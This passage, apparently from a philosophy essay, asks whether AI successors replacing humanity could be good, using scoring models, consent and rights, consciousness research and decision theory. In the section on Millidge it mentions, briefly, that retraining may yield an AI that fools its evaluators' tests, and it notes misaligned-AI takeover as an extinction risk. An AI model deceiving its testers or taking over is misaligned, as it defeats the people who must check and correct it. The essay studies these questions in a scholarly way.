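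Shiller and Sutton would agree, since both reject forcing succession on people. But consent requires more than the absence of violence. Suppose a company handed control of the world's governments, armies and power stations to an AI system that treated everyone kindly. No one would die, but billions of people would lose their say in how their societies were run. They could reasonably object even if the resulting future was no worse than the one they had expected.

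It's hard to say what would count as humanity's consent. If everyone had to agree, a single person could block any handover. A single person could also block a ban on handovers if that needed unanimity too. A majority vote would be easier to hold, but a majority isn't normally entitled to stop a minority from having children, and even a small minority could keep the species going. The rights of living people therefore rule out most of the ways humanity might actually lose the world to machines.

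Rights don't rule out every way of replacing humanity with AI. If everyone freely decided to have no children and to leave the Earth to artificial minds, this would violate no living person's rights. The people who would otherwise have been born could not complain, because they would never exist. Someone who thinks this peaceful ending would still be a great loss has to appeal to Cohen's principle, Frick's claim about the value of humanity, or a partial attachment to humankind. And if conscious machines already existed, they would presumably have rights too, so people could not simply switch them off to restore a human future.

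### Harms that leave the ranking unchanged

Broome objected to the intuition that adding people to the world makes it neither better nor worse, as long as their lives are neither very good nor very bad. He worried that a supposedly neutral addition can cancel out real harm. Frick calls this the "greediness objection", and it is a difficulty for anyone who appeals to incomparability.

Suppose, for example, that adding a person improves the world only if her well-being is above some level c, and that any value of c from 0 to 4 is admissible. Adding someone with a well-being of 3 changes the world's value by 3 − c, which ranges from +3 to −1, so the larger population is neither better nor worse. Now suppose that her arrival also lowers an existing person's well-being from 10 to 8. The total change is then 1 − c, which ranges from +1 to −3. The larger population is still not worse, even though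 someone has suffered a serious loss and nobody who would have existed anyway has gained.

The same thing happens in the two-score model. Subtracting the same amount from both of the successor's scores lowers its total by that amount on every weighting. The successor's future starts 5.5 points ahead when human goods have a weight of 0.5, so subtracting up to 5.5 from both scores still leaves it unranked against the human future. If a brutal transition takes 5 points off each score, the scores fall from 3 and 20 to −2 and 15, where a negative score means more harm than good. The successor's future still leads by 6.5 to 6 at one end of the range. At the other end its total is −0.3, so on some admissible weightings it is worse than an empty world. The permissive rule still allows people to choose it over the human future.

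Rabinowicz replied to Broome that this is how we should expect incomparability to behave. A small raise did not make the graduate's office career better than the adventurous one, and a small pay cut would not make it the worse of the two. If two options were equally good, any slight improvement to one would make it better, but incomparable options can remain incomparable after a small change. The harm still counts, because the brutal transition leads to a future five points worse on every weighting than the gentle transition would.

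His reply seems to succeed in defending the claim that the futures are incomparable, and it also limits what people may do. Under the permissive rule, an option is permissible only if no available option is better. If a gentle transition is possible, it is better than the brutal one, so the brutal one is impermissible even though the human future is not better than it. The objection still applies when no gentle transition is available. A company might say that it can hand over the world only by doing so quickly and greatly harming the people now living in it. A critic who relied on the ranking alone could not say that the company was choosing something worse. She would have to appeal to the rights of the people it would harm.

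Humans' own future can likewise get worse and remain incomparable with the successor's. When human goods have a weight of 0.9, the human future leads by 4.5 points, so people could make their civilisation worse by up to that amount on both scores and still be permitted to keep it. Using incomparability to defend humanity against successors would therefore also mean defending a considerably worse humanity.

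### Successors to a doomed humanity

So far the alternative to a successor has been a human future. In *Human extinction and AI* (2024), Lavazza and Vilaça imagine that there won't be one, because the Earth becomes completely uninhabitable for carbon-based life. They propose that people create successors made of silicon. Rather than copy particular human minds, engineers would give an AI system as much knowledge as possible and train it to behave as human beings typically do, with a preference for our better tendencies.

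The alternative to the successor is then an empty world, and the successor's future is better than that on every weighting in the two-score model. People don't have to decide how much alien goods matter compared with human ones, as long as they accept that both count for something. The objection that the futures cannot be ranked therefore doesn't apply to an ordinary successor of this kind, though it could apply if the successors suffered. The future that scored −2 and 15 is better than an empty world on most admissible weightings, but not when human goods have a weight above about 0.88.

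In a commentary on their article, Walter Glannon asked whether creating such beings could produce value. Many people think only sentient beings can be valuable for their own sake, and Lavazza and Vilaça do not assume that the successors they describe would be sentient. They reply that such machines could still be useful to something that is valuable for its own sake. The machines could bear witness to what human beings had done, and could try to develop conscious machines or repeat the natural processes that first produced conscious life on Earth.

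Bearing witness is a doubtful benefit if the witness feels nothing and no one will ever hear its testimony. If value requires sentience, a world with such a witness has no more value than an empty one. The hope of restarting conscious life is a much better reason to build the machines. Even a small chance of success would give a dead planet some prospect of a future worth having, provided the new life was not miserable.

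Lavazza and Vilaça also agree with Glannon that if the successors were totally different from us, human moral concepts would not apply to them. But they envision successors that would share some human values and goals, and they expect human value to survive in forms that may be unimaginable now but are "not necessarily incommensurable" with ours. They do not expect perfection. The successors would need freedom to adapt to a changed environment, so nobody could predict what kind of society they would create. People would also disagree about which human traits to pass on, and Lavazza and Vilaça suggest that machine learning might help make the selection less controversial.

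The other reasons for keeping humanity are also weaker in this case. Cohen's principle gives no reason to preserve a species that no one can save, although it might give a reason to preserve languages, works of art and scientific knowledge by leaving them to machines that could use them. Living people would keep their rights, but machines that took over only after the last human had died would not violate those rights.

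A successionist who points out that humanity will die out eventually whatever we do can extend this result only to successors that wait until then. If a human civilisation scoring 10 and 2 ran its full course and machines then added 3 and 20, the whole history would score 13 and 22, which is better on every weighting than the human future alone. It is also better than replacing humanity early, which would lose the human part and gain nothing in return. The argument that humanity is doomed anyway would be especially suspect if it came from people whose own machines were the threat, since they could save humanity by not building them.

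## Whether the argument also applies to our own distant descendants

Humanity might survive for a million years and end up with a world we would not recognise. People could redesign their bodies, merge their minds and take up pursuits we have no words for. This is a problem for anyone who rejects AI successors because the machines' future would be too strange to rank against ours. If strangeness prevents that ranking, we cannot rank our descendants' future either, and we would have no more reason to want it than to want the machines' future.

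Kaarel Hänni, an AI researcher who posts on the LessWrong forum as Kaarel, gives the fullest reply in a note called *on seeing the difference between profound and meaningless radically alien futures*. The objection he answers came up in a discussion about which future to steer towards. In it, we imagine watching videos from two futures. In one, alien AIs have promptly replaced everything remotely human, and in the other, humans have spent a million years growing into "galaxy-beings". Most of what we saw in either video would make no sense to us, and little of it would seem to matter.

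Even if our distant descendants' future and the AI successors' future are both too strange to rank against the life we know, one could still be better than the other. In the two-score model, for example, neither the successor nor its improved version could be ranked against the human future, but the improved version was better than the original. An opponent of AI successors can therefore answer the objection by giving some reason other than strangeness, which both futures share, to expect more from our descendants than from machines.

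Someone might accept the objection and distrust both futures. *Morally valuable post-human futures?*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, takes this position. Its writer values other minds only as far as their experience resembles human experience, fears that competition would make posthumans of any origin less like people and more like paperclip maximisers, and now finds the case for preventing human extinction less overwhelming. One reader replied that if our species had lacked love or humour and someone had invented it, many people would have been wrong to see no value in it. The writer denied that this would be a mistake. The reader then asked about aliens who have no experience like human pain and so see nothing bad in torturing humans.

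The reader's question about our distant descendants is a good reason not to measure value by likeness to ourselves. Likeness can still be evidence, since we can judge more confidently whether a life is going well when it resembles our own. But after a million years of change, we would have much less of this evidence about our descendants.

### Familiar projects and a trusted route

Hänni replies in part that our descendants' world would contain more of what we already care about. People today try to understand things, develop technologies, raise families, make friends and teach, and some of these projects could continue into the very far future. He compares this to evolution, in which a modern species usually has more in common with its ancestors than with other species from its ancestors' time. Humans, for example, have more in common with the fish we descend from than with jellyfish of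 the same period.

This is a claim about value, because it identifies something good that one future would contain and the other might lack, but it is limited. We are closer to that fish than to the jellyfish, yet a fish would like almost nothing about a city. Hänni accepts that the surviving projects would have grown into "crazy things", with many aspects that we would not immediately find appealing. Machines might also continue some human projects, such as mathematics, so the point about projects is strongest against AIs that have no interest in anything people started.

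Hänni puts more weight on how the human future would come about. Our own developing moral sense, culture and laws would have guided each decision, including decisions about how to change that culture and those laws. He thinks people care about this partly for its own sake, as a nation may want to govern itself even if foreigners would govern it slightly better. This too is a claim about value. But he thinks people care mostly because they expect their own standards to get things right, or at least more right than the alternatives would. In that case, the fact that our standards guided the process is evidence that the resulting future is good, and the strength of that evidence depends on the standards' record.

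### What a glimpse of the future can tell us

Hänni also argues that watching the videos is a poor way to judge a future, because the longer a civilisation develops, the more thought it takes to see whether things are going well. He suggests that a viewer work through the civilisation's decisions in the order people made them. She would learn the context, hear the arguments, become clever enough to follow them and perhaps try some of the experiences. After a million years of this, she might see far more value in the human future than she did at first.

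This point is only about evidence, and it applies to the machines' future too. The viewer could spend another million years working through the machines' decisions, and until she does, her first impression of their videos is no more reliable than her first impression of the humans' videos. Hänni needs a further reason to expect the machines' future to disappoint the viewer.

Hänni also concedes something that weakens his case. He expects that if the viewer did her thinking mostly alone, she would still find the human world quite empty compared with what it could have been. She would probably also find other versions of her own reflection silly. Hänni compares her to a child who could become either a mathematician or a composer, and who would think the other life much worse whichever she became. Carlsmith's doubt about whether human values converge therefore applies even to a single person's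 values.

Hänni thinks the viewer may be right that the human world has gone badly wrong, and that she need not defer to the people who live there. He therefore doesn't accept every future that is good by its own standards. He still holds that we should now expect a human future to contain many profound things we can't yet understand, and an alien one to contain a great deal of valueless nonsense. He attributes the viewer's disappointment to her having grown up alone, whereas people already form their values together and should go on doing so. This explains why she would disagree with the galaxy-beings, but not why they would be right. If several careful ways of reflecting would each lead people to reject the conclusions reached by the others, we need a reason to trust the one our descendants happen to follow.

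### Choosing from inside a life

Asking people to choose between whole histories may also make them forget how much they care. Hänni gives the example of someone who badly wants a family. If we ask her how much she wants some region of space and time to contain a being with a family, she may hardly know what to answer. He thinks people say "whatever" too readily to questions like this, and suggests that they instead imagine living in the future they are judging.

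This matters directly for comparing whole futures, because there we look at each history from outside. Hänni allows that the outside question might just restate the ordinary one, in which case both should have the same answer. But he thinks hardly anyone has made their answers to the two questions consistent. If he is right, having no preference between the two videos is weak evidence that the futures are incomparable, because it may result from how we ask the question.

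The inside view also concerns value, since a person's own projects may give her reasons that a spectator would not have. But these reasons differ from person to person. Sutton has spent his career trying to understand and build intelligence, so he might care more about machine successors when he thinks from inside his own life than when he compares histories. No one alive today is living the life of a galaxy-being, so none of us has the reasons that living such a life might give.

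### Gradual steps

Humanity would reach the distant future through a long series of changes. If life at each stage is better than life at the stage before, and one standard covers every step, transitivity implies that life at the last stage is better than life at the first, however long the series. We might then not need to judge the distant future directly. For example, if a civilisation starts with scores of 10 for human goods and 2 for new goods, and each step raises at least one score and lowers neither, it ends up better on every admissible weighting, however strange it has become.

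If our distant descendants' lives are incomparable with ours, then either some step along the way was not an improvement, or people changed the standard they used to judge improvement.

An example with four stages and invented scores shows how the standard can change. People at the first stage give human goods a weight of 0.8, their descendants at the second stage give them 0.65, and those at the third give them 0.5.

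| Stage | Human goods | New goods | Total at w = 0.8 | Total at w = 0.65 | Total at w = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10 | 2 | 8.4 | 7.2 | 6 |
| Second | 9 | 8 | 8.8 | 8.65 | 8.5 |
| Third | 6 | 15 | 7.8 | 9.15 | 10.5 |
| Fourth | 3 | 20 | 6.4 | 8.95 | 11.5 |

Each generation makes life better by its own weighting. The first raises its score from 8.4 to 8.8, the second from 8.65 to 9.15, and the third from 10.5 to 11.5. But the first generation would rate the final stage two points below the stage it started from. This doesn't violate transitivity, because "better" meant something slightly different at each step. If every weight from 0.5 to 0.9 is admissible, the first and last stages can't be ranked against each other.

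Whether the last stage is really better depends on why the weight fell, which the scores don't show. Later generations might have discovered that their ancestors overrated human goods, in which case life did improve. Or they might have grown used to having less friendship and more of something else, and adjusted their values to fit.

Hänni relies on this distinction in a companion note, *Positives of a future with human capability improvement over an AI future*. He says that if an AI that wanted only some pattern of molecules replaced our society, that would not show that we had valued the pattern all along. But if people became wiser and concluded after careful reflection that they should make the pattern, perhaps they should. His advice to work through a civilisation's decisions in order suggests a test, in which someone from the first stage follows the arguments that changed people's minds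 and says whether she finds them convincing. But her approval would prove little if following the arguments also changed her tastes, as becoming a vampire does in Paul's example.

In *thinking (ever better) will continue*, a note in the series *An Advent of Thought* (2025), Hänni argues that thinking probably has no end, partly because the question of how to think is itself inexhaustible. If so, every generation's standard is open to revision by the next, and nobody can settle the matter by waiting for a final generation to find the correct weighting.

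Even if each change were a real improvement, it would follow only that later people live better than earlier ones. We could not conclude that the human future is better than the machine future, because the machines could improve too, and their improvements might be larger.

### Whether AI successors could take the same route

AI successors might go through these stages with us. Faggella titled an interview with the computer scientist Scott Aaronson *AGI That Evolves Our Values Without Replacing Them*, which describes the hope well. Such machines would be our descendants in Roden's wide sense, but so would a paperclip maximiser that people had built. Hänni's reply depends on whether human standards guided the development.

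Beren Millidge (2025), in *The Biosingularity Alignment Problem Seems Harder than AI Alignment*, argues that people could guide machines more reliably than they could guide enhanced humans. He imagines engineers selecting and editing embryos to produce people far more intelligent than anyone alive. At roughly $100,000 each, a trillion dollars a year would pay for ten million of them. He regards them as effectively a successor species and thinks everyone else would soon depend on their goodwill.

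Millidge sees little reason to count on our distant descendants to share our values. Human beings want power and status, and clever ones can hide their intentions. Nobody can reliably read a person's thoughts, return a brain to an earlier state or make exact copies of someone who turned out well. Engineers can inspect some of an AI's reasoning, restore an earlier version when training goes wrong, and run copies under different conditions. They can also repeat these experiments quickly, whereas it takes about 20 years to see how a child turns out. Millidge adds that the moral values people most want to pass on are mainly cultural and linguistic. If he is right, human language may do more than biological descent to pass them on, and machines can learn from that language too.

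This is a serious challenge to anyone who trusts our descendants because they are human. But correction works only while people can recognise mistakes. Millidge himself notes that engineers who keep retraining an AI until it seems well behaved may have either removed the fault or produced an AI that fools their tests. And once machines make decisions that people can't follow, human standards no longer guide the process, even if they guided its early stages.

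Hänni wrote *Positives of a future with human capability improvement over an AI future* as a reply to Millidge. He assumes that small changes to how a mind is built generally change its values only a little, and that humanity's values are already pretty good, so slightly modified humans should have pretty good values too. He compares three ways for a person to become more intelligent: taking a course in linear algebra, having gene therapy that changes one genetic variant, or replacing herself with a new mind she has trained from scratch. Hänni thinks replacement is by far the worst option, and that building AI to succeed humanity resembles it. He concedes that the new mind would share some human culture, but still calls it "some totally new guy".

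The smoothness argument supports small changes in values better than large ones. Even if each generation's values differ only slightly from its parents', the differences could add up to a change of any size over thousands of generations. Hänni's other argument holds up better over long periods. Biological change would be slow compared with human thought, so people, institutions and governments could consider each step more carefully. AI developers could in principle allow the same care by moving slowly and not building each new system until people had studied the last one.

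A reader of Hänni's note would happily hand the future to about ten healthier and more intelligent clones of himself, each with different genetic edits so they would not all go wrong in the same way. He would also accept a few psychopaths among enhanced humans, because the others could deal with them. This suggests another condition for a shared route, that no single successor should be able to escape correction by the rest.

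*AI as the slightly unbeatable opponent* argues that giving up control to something smarter should be relatively normal, because children have generally been smarter than their parents. But children spend years in their parents' world before they run it, and the generations overlap for decades, so each can object to what the other is doing. A company that handed the world over to AI within a few years would leave out most of this gradual transition.

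The four-stage chain shows how much the pace could matter. People at the first stage would refuse an immediate move to the fourth, because it would take them from 8.4 to 6.4 on their own weighting. Yet their descendants reach the fourth stage in three steps that each generation welcomes. A defender of gradual change will say that people learned something on the way, while a critic will say that their standards slipped too slowly for anyone to object. The same dispute would arise about machines that had taken every step alongside people. Hänni's appeal to the route would then support human and machine descendants alike, and someone who still preferred the human ones would need another reason, such as partiality.

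Hänni also prefers a human future. He says that it would be very bad for enhanced people to kill everyone else, but that the future would still be human, which he considers pretty important. In *kh's shortform*, a collection of his short posts and replies, he adds that a society of uploaded human minds would still be good, so he isn't attached to biology as such. But the killers' ancestry seems to give their victims little reason for comfort. A peaceful AI successor that let those people live would be better for them, whatever one thought of the far future.

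### The abolition of slavery

We can test the argument from gradual steps against past moral change, where we can see both ends of the chain. The British Parliament banned the slave trade in 1807 and in 1833 passed an act to end slavery in most of the empire. Many of the people it freed still had to work for their former owners as "apprentices", largely without pay, until 1838. A slaveholder of 1750 might have found the result as wrong-headed as we would find the galaxy-beings' world, which raises the question of whether we call abolition progress only because we hold the standards that prevailed.

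There is good reason to think that abolition was an improvement even by standards that people already had in 1750. Slavery caused enormous suffering, and people already knew that suffering was bad. Enslaved people did not need later moral theories to object to being whipped, sold or separated from their children. Many slaveholders also accepted the golden rule but failed to apply it to the people they owned. A weighting that ignored the interests of enslaved people would rank the stages differently, but it isn't admissible.

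Other changes fit the shifting standard better. A medieval monk who saw a modern secular city might admire its hospitals and still think its people had lost the main purpose of life. We could show him that fewer children dying is an improvement by his own standards, but probably not that personal freedom makes up for the decline of prayer. If we think the whole change was an improvement, that may be partly because we grew up after it.

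Our distant descendants could also do better than us on standards we already hold, even if their world and ours could not be ranked in other respects. If their world contained no torture or slavery, we would have a reason to welcome it even if everything else about it baffled us. We would have the same reason to welcome a machine civilisation that had abolished both, but not a human one that had brought slavery back.

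Slavery also shows that a society's own standards can lead it badly wrong. The Atlantic slave trade grew for centuries under laws that European societies made for themselves, and many of the lawmakers thought those laws reasonable. Enslaved people had no vote on them, so the development that lawmakers saw as their society guiding itself was forced on others. A similar problem could arise with AI successors that people raise and correct. If the successors were conscious, restoring an earlier version whenever one disagreed with us might produce agreement without any evidence that we were right.

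## How uncertainty and irreversibility change the choice

People have to choose without knowing which future will follow. Whether a government hands control to machines or refuses to, its choice could lead to many different futures, so it has to decide based on how likely each one is. Adding these probabilities to the two-score model can produce a ranking of the choices even where the finished futures had none.

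### When either future could fail

In that model, the human future scores 2 + 8w and the successor's future scores 20 − 17w, where w is the weight on human goods and any value from 0.5 to 0.9 is admissible. If there is a chance p that the successor's future turns out to be valueless, scoring 0 for both kinds of good, its expected score (the average weighted by probability) is (1 − p)(20 − 17w).

At a weight of 0.5, the most favorable to the successor, the human future scores 6 and a successful successor scores 11.5. The human future therefore has the higher expected score if (1 − p) × 11.5 is less than 6, which means p is above about 0.48. At higher weights a smaller p is enough, and above 0.72 the human future is ahead even if p is zero. So if p is above about 0.48, the human future is ahead on every admissible weighting, and the permissive rule no longer allows people to choose the successor.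 People don't have to settle how much alien goods count to reach this conclusion.

The threshold depends on the range of weights and on how bad failure would be. If w could be as low as 0, the human future would total 2 at that weight and the successor's would total 20, so p would have to be above 0.9. If instead a failed successor filled the world with suffering and scored −10 for both kinds of good, a p of about 0.26 would be enough.

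Humanity could fail too, for instance by dying out in a war or a pandemic. If the chance of this is q, the human future's expected score is (1 − q)(2 + 8w), and it is ahead on every weighting when (1 − p) × 11.5 is less than (1 − q) × 6. This happens when the ratio of the successor's chance of success to humanity's, (1 − p)/(1 − q), is below about 0.52, the same threshold as before. At the other end of the range, w is 0.9, and if neither fails, the human future scores 9.2 and the successor's 4.7. The successor's future is therefore ahead on every weighting when the ratio is above 9.2/4.7, or about 1.96.

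| Chance the successor fails (p) | Chance humanity fails (q) | Ratio (1 − p)/(1 − q) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 | Unranked |
| 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.5 | Human future better |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.8 | Unranked |
| 0.1 | 0.6 | 2.25 | Successor's future better |

Risk can favour either future. If both are equally likely to fail, they stay unranked however high the risk is. In Lavazza and Vilaça's extreme case, humanity is certain to fail (q = 1), so any successor with some chance of success is better.

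In *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) puts the chance that humanity avoids a near-total loss of value this century above 80%. This would make q less than 0.2 for the century, so a p above 0.58 would be enough for the human future to be better on every weighting. But MacAskill counts a takeover by misaligned AI as one possible cause of such a loss, and declining to build successors would lower q by avoiding much of that danger.

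### Why a machine future might be empty

One reason to think p is high is that a capable AI may have no experiences. Engineers build AI systems to perform tasks, and a system could perform them very well without feeling anything. Suppose a developer believed that intelligence is what makes a mind valuable, and replaced humanity with the most intelligent system he could build. If intelligence doesn't bring experience with it, nobody would be left who could enjoy anything or notice the mistake.

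Derek Shiller, whose case for artificial replacement relied on conscious successors, has since worked on how to weigh evidence about whether AI systems are conscious. *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (Shiller, Duffy and colleagues, 2026) combines 13 views of what consciousness requires, from scientific theories to the informal idea that conscious things seem like people. Experts estimated how likely the leading language models of 2024 were to have each of 206 properties, such as an internal model of themselves. For each view, the calculation starts from a one-in-six probability that the system is conscious, then raises or lowers it based on the properties that view treats as evidence.

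Combining the views gave a median probability of 0.08 for the language models. The same method gave 0.85 for humans, about 0.5 for chickens and 0.006 for ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s. For the language models, views that emphasise biology gave results as low as 0.02, while one that emphasises complex thought gave 0.57.

Shiller and his co-authors do not endorse the figure of 8%, because it depends heavily on the starting probability of one in six, which they don't claim is correct. They have more confidence in the direction and strength of the evidence, which was about 0.43 times as likely if the models were conscious as if they were not. Someone who started at 50% and applied that ratio would end up at about 30%. The data are also limited, since only six experts answered every question about language models.

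Two neuroscientists who helped develop the global workspace theory offer a second assessment. On this theory, most of what the brain does is unconscious, and information becomes conscious when it enters a shared workspace that makes it available for speech, reasoning and control. Researchers at Anthropic reported something similar in the company's model Claude Sonnet 4.5. They identified internal representations that the model was disposed to put into words. When they replaced the representation of "Spanish" with that of "French" while the model was reading a Spanish passage, it answered that the passage was in French and gave "Bonjour" as the word for hello. Yet it went on writing in Spanish, which suggests that this automatic skill did not depend on the workspace.

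Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, find many parallels between Claude and the human brain but urge caution. Claude has no body and no lasting memory of past episodes, and it largely lacks the self-sustaining activity of a resting brain. They also wanted better evidence that information enters Claude's workspace abruptly and all-or-nothing, as it does in people, and later analyses supplied some. Dehaene and Naccache equate being conscious of something with having it in the workspace, so a reader who thinks experience is something more could accept every finding and still doubt that Claude feels anything.

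Neither assessment gives a value for p. In the comments on *Digital Consciousness Model Results and Key Takeaways* (arvomm, Clatterbuck and colleagues, 2026), a shorter account of the first assessment, Shiller warned against plugging the results directly into rough calculations. A future successor might differ greatly from a language model of 2024, especially if its designers set out to make it conscious. Conscious machines might also have nothing good in their lives, and some people think unconscious machines could still achieve something worthwhile. But when serious theories disagree this widely, a p above 0.48 is a real possibility for a successor built without special attention to consciousness.

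### Two paths and a small improvement

These calculations involved taking an expected score at each weighting and then checking whether all the weightings gave the same result. In *Take the sugar* (2010), the philosopher Caspar Hare presents a puzzle that casts doubt on this method. He considers someone who has no preference between two items, even if either is slightly improved. In his example, a coin toss decides which of two closed boxes holds which item, and one box also contains a dollar.

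We can replace the boxes with two paths of AI development. Suppose, artificially, that a hidden coin toss has already settled where each path leads. If the coin landed heads, the plain path leads to the human future and the improved path leads to the successor's. If it landed tails, the destinations are swapped. The improved path also makes whichever future it reaches slightly better, by one point on every weighting.

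| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Plain path | Human future | Successor's future |
| Improved path | Improved successor's future | Improved human future |

The improvement is too small to settle any comparison between a human future and a successor's. Must people take the improved path?

One answer is that people must take the improved path. Both paths offer an even chance of either kind of future, but the improved path adds something good, and the plain path offers nothing to make up for it. Hare strengthens this answer with a second case. Suppose there is only one path, a coin decides where it leads, and people choose only whether to add the improvement. Obviously they should add it. The possible outcomes and their probabilities are the same as in the first case, so if those are all that matter, people must take the improved path there too.

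Prospectism, the theory Hare leans towards, gives this answer. On prospectism, an option is permissible only if it has the highest expected value on at least one consistent way of filling the gaps in a person's preferences. The two-score model works similarly, with admissible weightings in place of completed preferences. The plain path's expected score is 8.75 when w is 0.5 and 6.95 when w is 0.9, and the improved path is one point ahead at every weight.

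The opposite answer starts from what people would prefer if they could see how the coin landed. If it landed heads, they would be choosing between the human future and an improved version of the successor's. If it landed tails, they would be choosing between the successor's future and an improved version of the human one. Both pairs are unranked, so people know in advance that they would have no preference once they saw the coin. It seems odd that they should have to pick a particular option just because they haven't seen the coin yet.

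Bales, Cohen and Handfield, in *Decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences*, defend the second answer. They propose a principle called Competitiveness. Under it, an action is permissible if its outcome is no worse than that of any alternative, however the world turns out. Both paths meet this condition, so people may take either.

They also deny that the improvement counts as a reason to take the improved path. Suppose someone loses all her possessions in a fire, and a charity offers her one of two closed boxes. A coin toss decided which box got a voucher for a suit shop and which got one for a casual clothes shop. The right-hand box also contains a dollar. If the coin landed heads, the casual voucher is in the left-hand box, and each box also contains a suit. She wants a suit together with the casual voucher far more than any other outcome, and only the left-hand box can give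 her both. But if she considers each item separately, the boxes offer the same chance of each voucher and of a suit, and the right-hand box adds a dollar, so she would choose the wrong box.

The example is a good warning about futures, because the goods in a civilisation may depend on each other as the suit and the voucher do. But it doesn't affect Hare's second argument, which compares whole outcomes and their probabilities. Bales and his co-authors answer that argument separately. With a single path, adding the improvement is clearly right because it gives a better result whichever way the coin landed. That explanation doesn't apply when there are two paths.

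Bales and colleagues add that prospectism requires people to take the improved path only when the odds are balanced. Suppose a die is rolled instead, so that the plain path has a five-in-six chance of leading to the successor's future and the improved path has a five-in-six chance of leading to the human one. Prospectism then permits either path, whereas adding an improvement to a single path would be right at any odds. They find this mismatch surprising, but it looks correct in the two-score model. When w is 0.5, the plain path scores 10.58 and the improved path 7.92. When w is 0.9, the plain path scores 5.45 and the improved path 9.45. The ranking changes because the paths now differ in which future they are likely to lead to, and that matters far more than a one-point improvement.

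Bader had already defended the first answer in *Stochastic dominance and opaque sweetening* (2017). In *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, Francis and Gustafsson (2025) defend it with a new argument and reply to the appeal to full information. Someone who can bet on heads, on tails or not at all knows that she would prefer one of the bets to not betting if she had full information. She may still be right not to bet, so people can't always copy the attitudes they would have if they knew everything.

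The positive argument adds a third path, which is the plain path with its destinations swapped, so heads leads to the successor's future and tails to the human one. The improved path is better than this third path whichever way the coin landed. If swapping the destinations makes no difference, the plain path is exactly as good as the third, so the improved path is also better than the plain one.

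To show that the exchange makes no difference, Francis and Gustafsson use an outcome that is worse than the other two in every respect. The valueless future can be that outcome. If a coin toss decides between the human future and the valueless one, it shouldn't matter which side of the coin brings which future. The same is true if the toss decides between the successor's future and the valueless one. The next step involves four gambles over three equally likely states of the world.

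| Gamble | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Human | Successor | Valueless |
| Second | Valueless | Successor | Human |
| Third | Successor | Valueless | Human |
| Fourth | Successor | Human | Valueless |

Each gamble differs from the one above it only in that the valueless future has swapped places with one of the others, and we agreed that such a swap makes no difference. The first gamble must therefore be exactly as good as the fourth. Those two differ only in that the human future and the successor's future have swapped places, so that swap makes no difference either.

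The argument assumes that "at least as preferred as" is transitive and that people comparing two gambles can ignore any state in which both have the same outcome. Both assumptions seem more secure than the idea that people may refuse a free improvement because they would have no preference if they saw how the coin landed, so Hare's first answer looks better.

The threshold of 0.48 doesn't depend on this verdict, because Competitiveness never conflicts with it. If humanity is safe and the successor might fail, keeping humanity isn't worse in any state, so Competitiveness permits keeping humanity at any value of p. Bales and colleagues also find a stronger principle attractive. When only some of the options are never worse than the alternatives in any state, it requires people to choose one of those options. If humanity were perfectly safe, a 1% chance that the successor's future was valueless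 would then oblige people to keep humanity. If the successor were perfectly safe, a 1% chance of human extinction would oblige them to hand over the world. Neither conclusion is credible when so much else is at stake. Francis and Gustafsson also show that a close relative of this principle leads to circular preferences, with a first gamble preferred to a second, the second to a third, and the third to the first.

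### Keeping the choice open

Preserving humanity this century keeps both futures possible, because people's descendants can still hand the world over to machines in the next. A handover now probably couldn't be undone. The machines might keep human DNA and raise new people from it, but that would be up to them.

Suppose p is 0.4. This is below the threshold, so handing over now and keeping humanity for good are unranked. Suppose also that a period of research would show for certain, with no downside, whether the successor's future would be valueless. People could then wait for the result and hand over only if it showed that the future would not be valueless.

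| Policy | Expected score at w = 0.5 | Expected score at w = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Hand over now | 6.9 | 2.82 |
| Keep humanity for good | 6 | 9.2 |
| Wait, then hand over if the successor passes | 9.3 | 6.5 |

Waiting is better than handing over now on every admissible weighting. It has the same 60% chance of leading to a successful successor, and in the other 40% of cases people keep the human future instead of getting nothing. This gives successionists a reason to wait that doesn't require them to value humanity more than they already do. But waiting and never handing over remain unranked, so the argument counts against handing over now without settling whether replacement should ever happen.

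Real research could reduce the uncertainty about p, but not eliminate it. According to *The state of AI consciousness research*, methods from cognitive science can already narrow the range of plausible answers. Dehaene and Naccache suggest tests such as showing a model images at gradually increasing contrast to see whether its workspace switches on suddenly, as their theory predicts for conscious perception. People could run tests like this on machines that control nothing. They would then learn much of what Roden hoped to learn by making posthumans, while they could still act on the answer.

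MacAskill argues more broadly for keeping options open. He thinks we should act as if we have almost no idea what the best achievable futures would look like, and that it would be a great mistake to commit to one vision today. He proposes aiming instead for what he calls viatopia, a state from which society can guide itself towards a near-best outcome, whatever that turns out to be. In this state, the risk of catastrophe would probably be very low, many moral views could flourish, and people would make major decisions thoughtfully.

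Preserving humanity is not enough to reach that state, because a permanent dictatorship could keep billions of people alive while forbidding anyone to reconsider its values. The case for delay therefore also supports protecting the institutions that let people change their minds. MacAskill's proposals for keeping options open include preventing autocracy and making some commitments explicitly temporary.

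### What delay costs and what it cannot reveal

The most serious risk of waiting is that a disaster might destroy humanity before any successor existed. If the chance of this is r, we multiply both scores for the waiting policy by 1 − r. Waiting is still better than handing over now on every weighting as long as r is below about 0.26, because 6.9/9.3 is about 0.74. This limit is high, but it assumes that the research gives a conclusive answer. If people learned nothing and handed over anyway, any added risk would make waiting worse than handing over now.

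MacAskill's figures suggest that better decisions could be worth a good deal of risk. He thinks we should expect a future in which humanity survives to achieve less than 10% of the value of the best feasible one. If the figure is 10% and the chance of survival is 80%, raising the 10% to 12.5% would be worth as much as removing all danger of catastrophe. Under the same assumptions, a delay that cut the chance of survival to 70% would break even if it raised the value of a surviving future to about 11.4%. But these percentages place every future on one scale, so someone who thinks many futures are incomparable would have to repeat the calculation for each admissible weighting.

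Lost time matters less than it may seem. If a successor civilisation would last a billion years, waiting a thousand years shortens its history by a millionth. People alive today have more to lose from a delay, since they may die of diseases that advanced AI could have cured. But AI could cure diseases without replacing humanity, so delaying succession need not delay the cures.

Delay also has to bind every developer. If careful developers wait while a reckless one builds a successor without checking whether it feels anything, the result may be worse than what the careful developers would have built. This risk is a reason to seek agreements that cover all developers, but it gives careful developers little reason to hurry if their own successor has a high chance of being valueless.

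A successionist might reply that waiting cannot reveal a ranking that does not exist. Someone who waits to learn which of two incomparable futures is better will wait forever, and in practice she will have chosen humanity without giving a reason. The reply is right about the comparison between the two successful futures, so an advocate of delay should not promise to discover the correct value of w.

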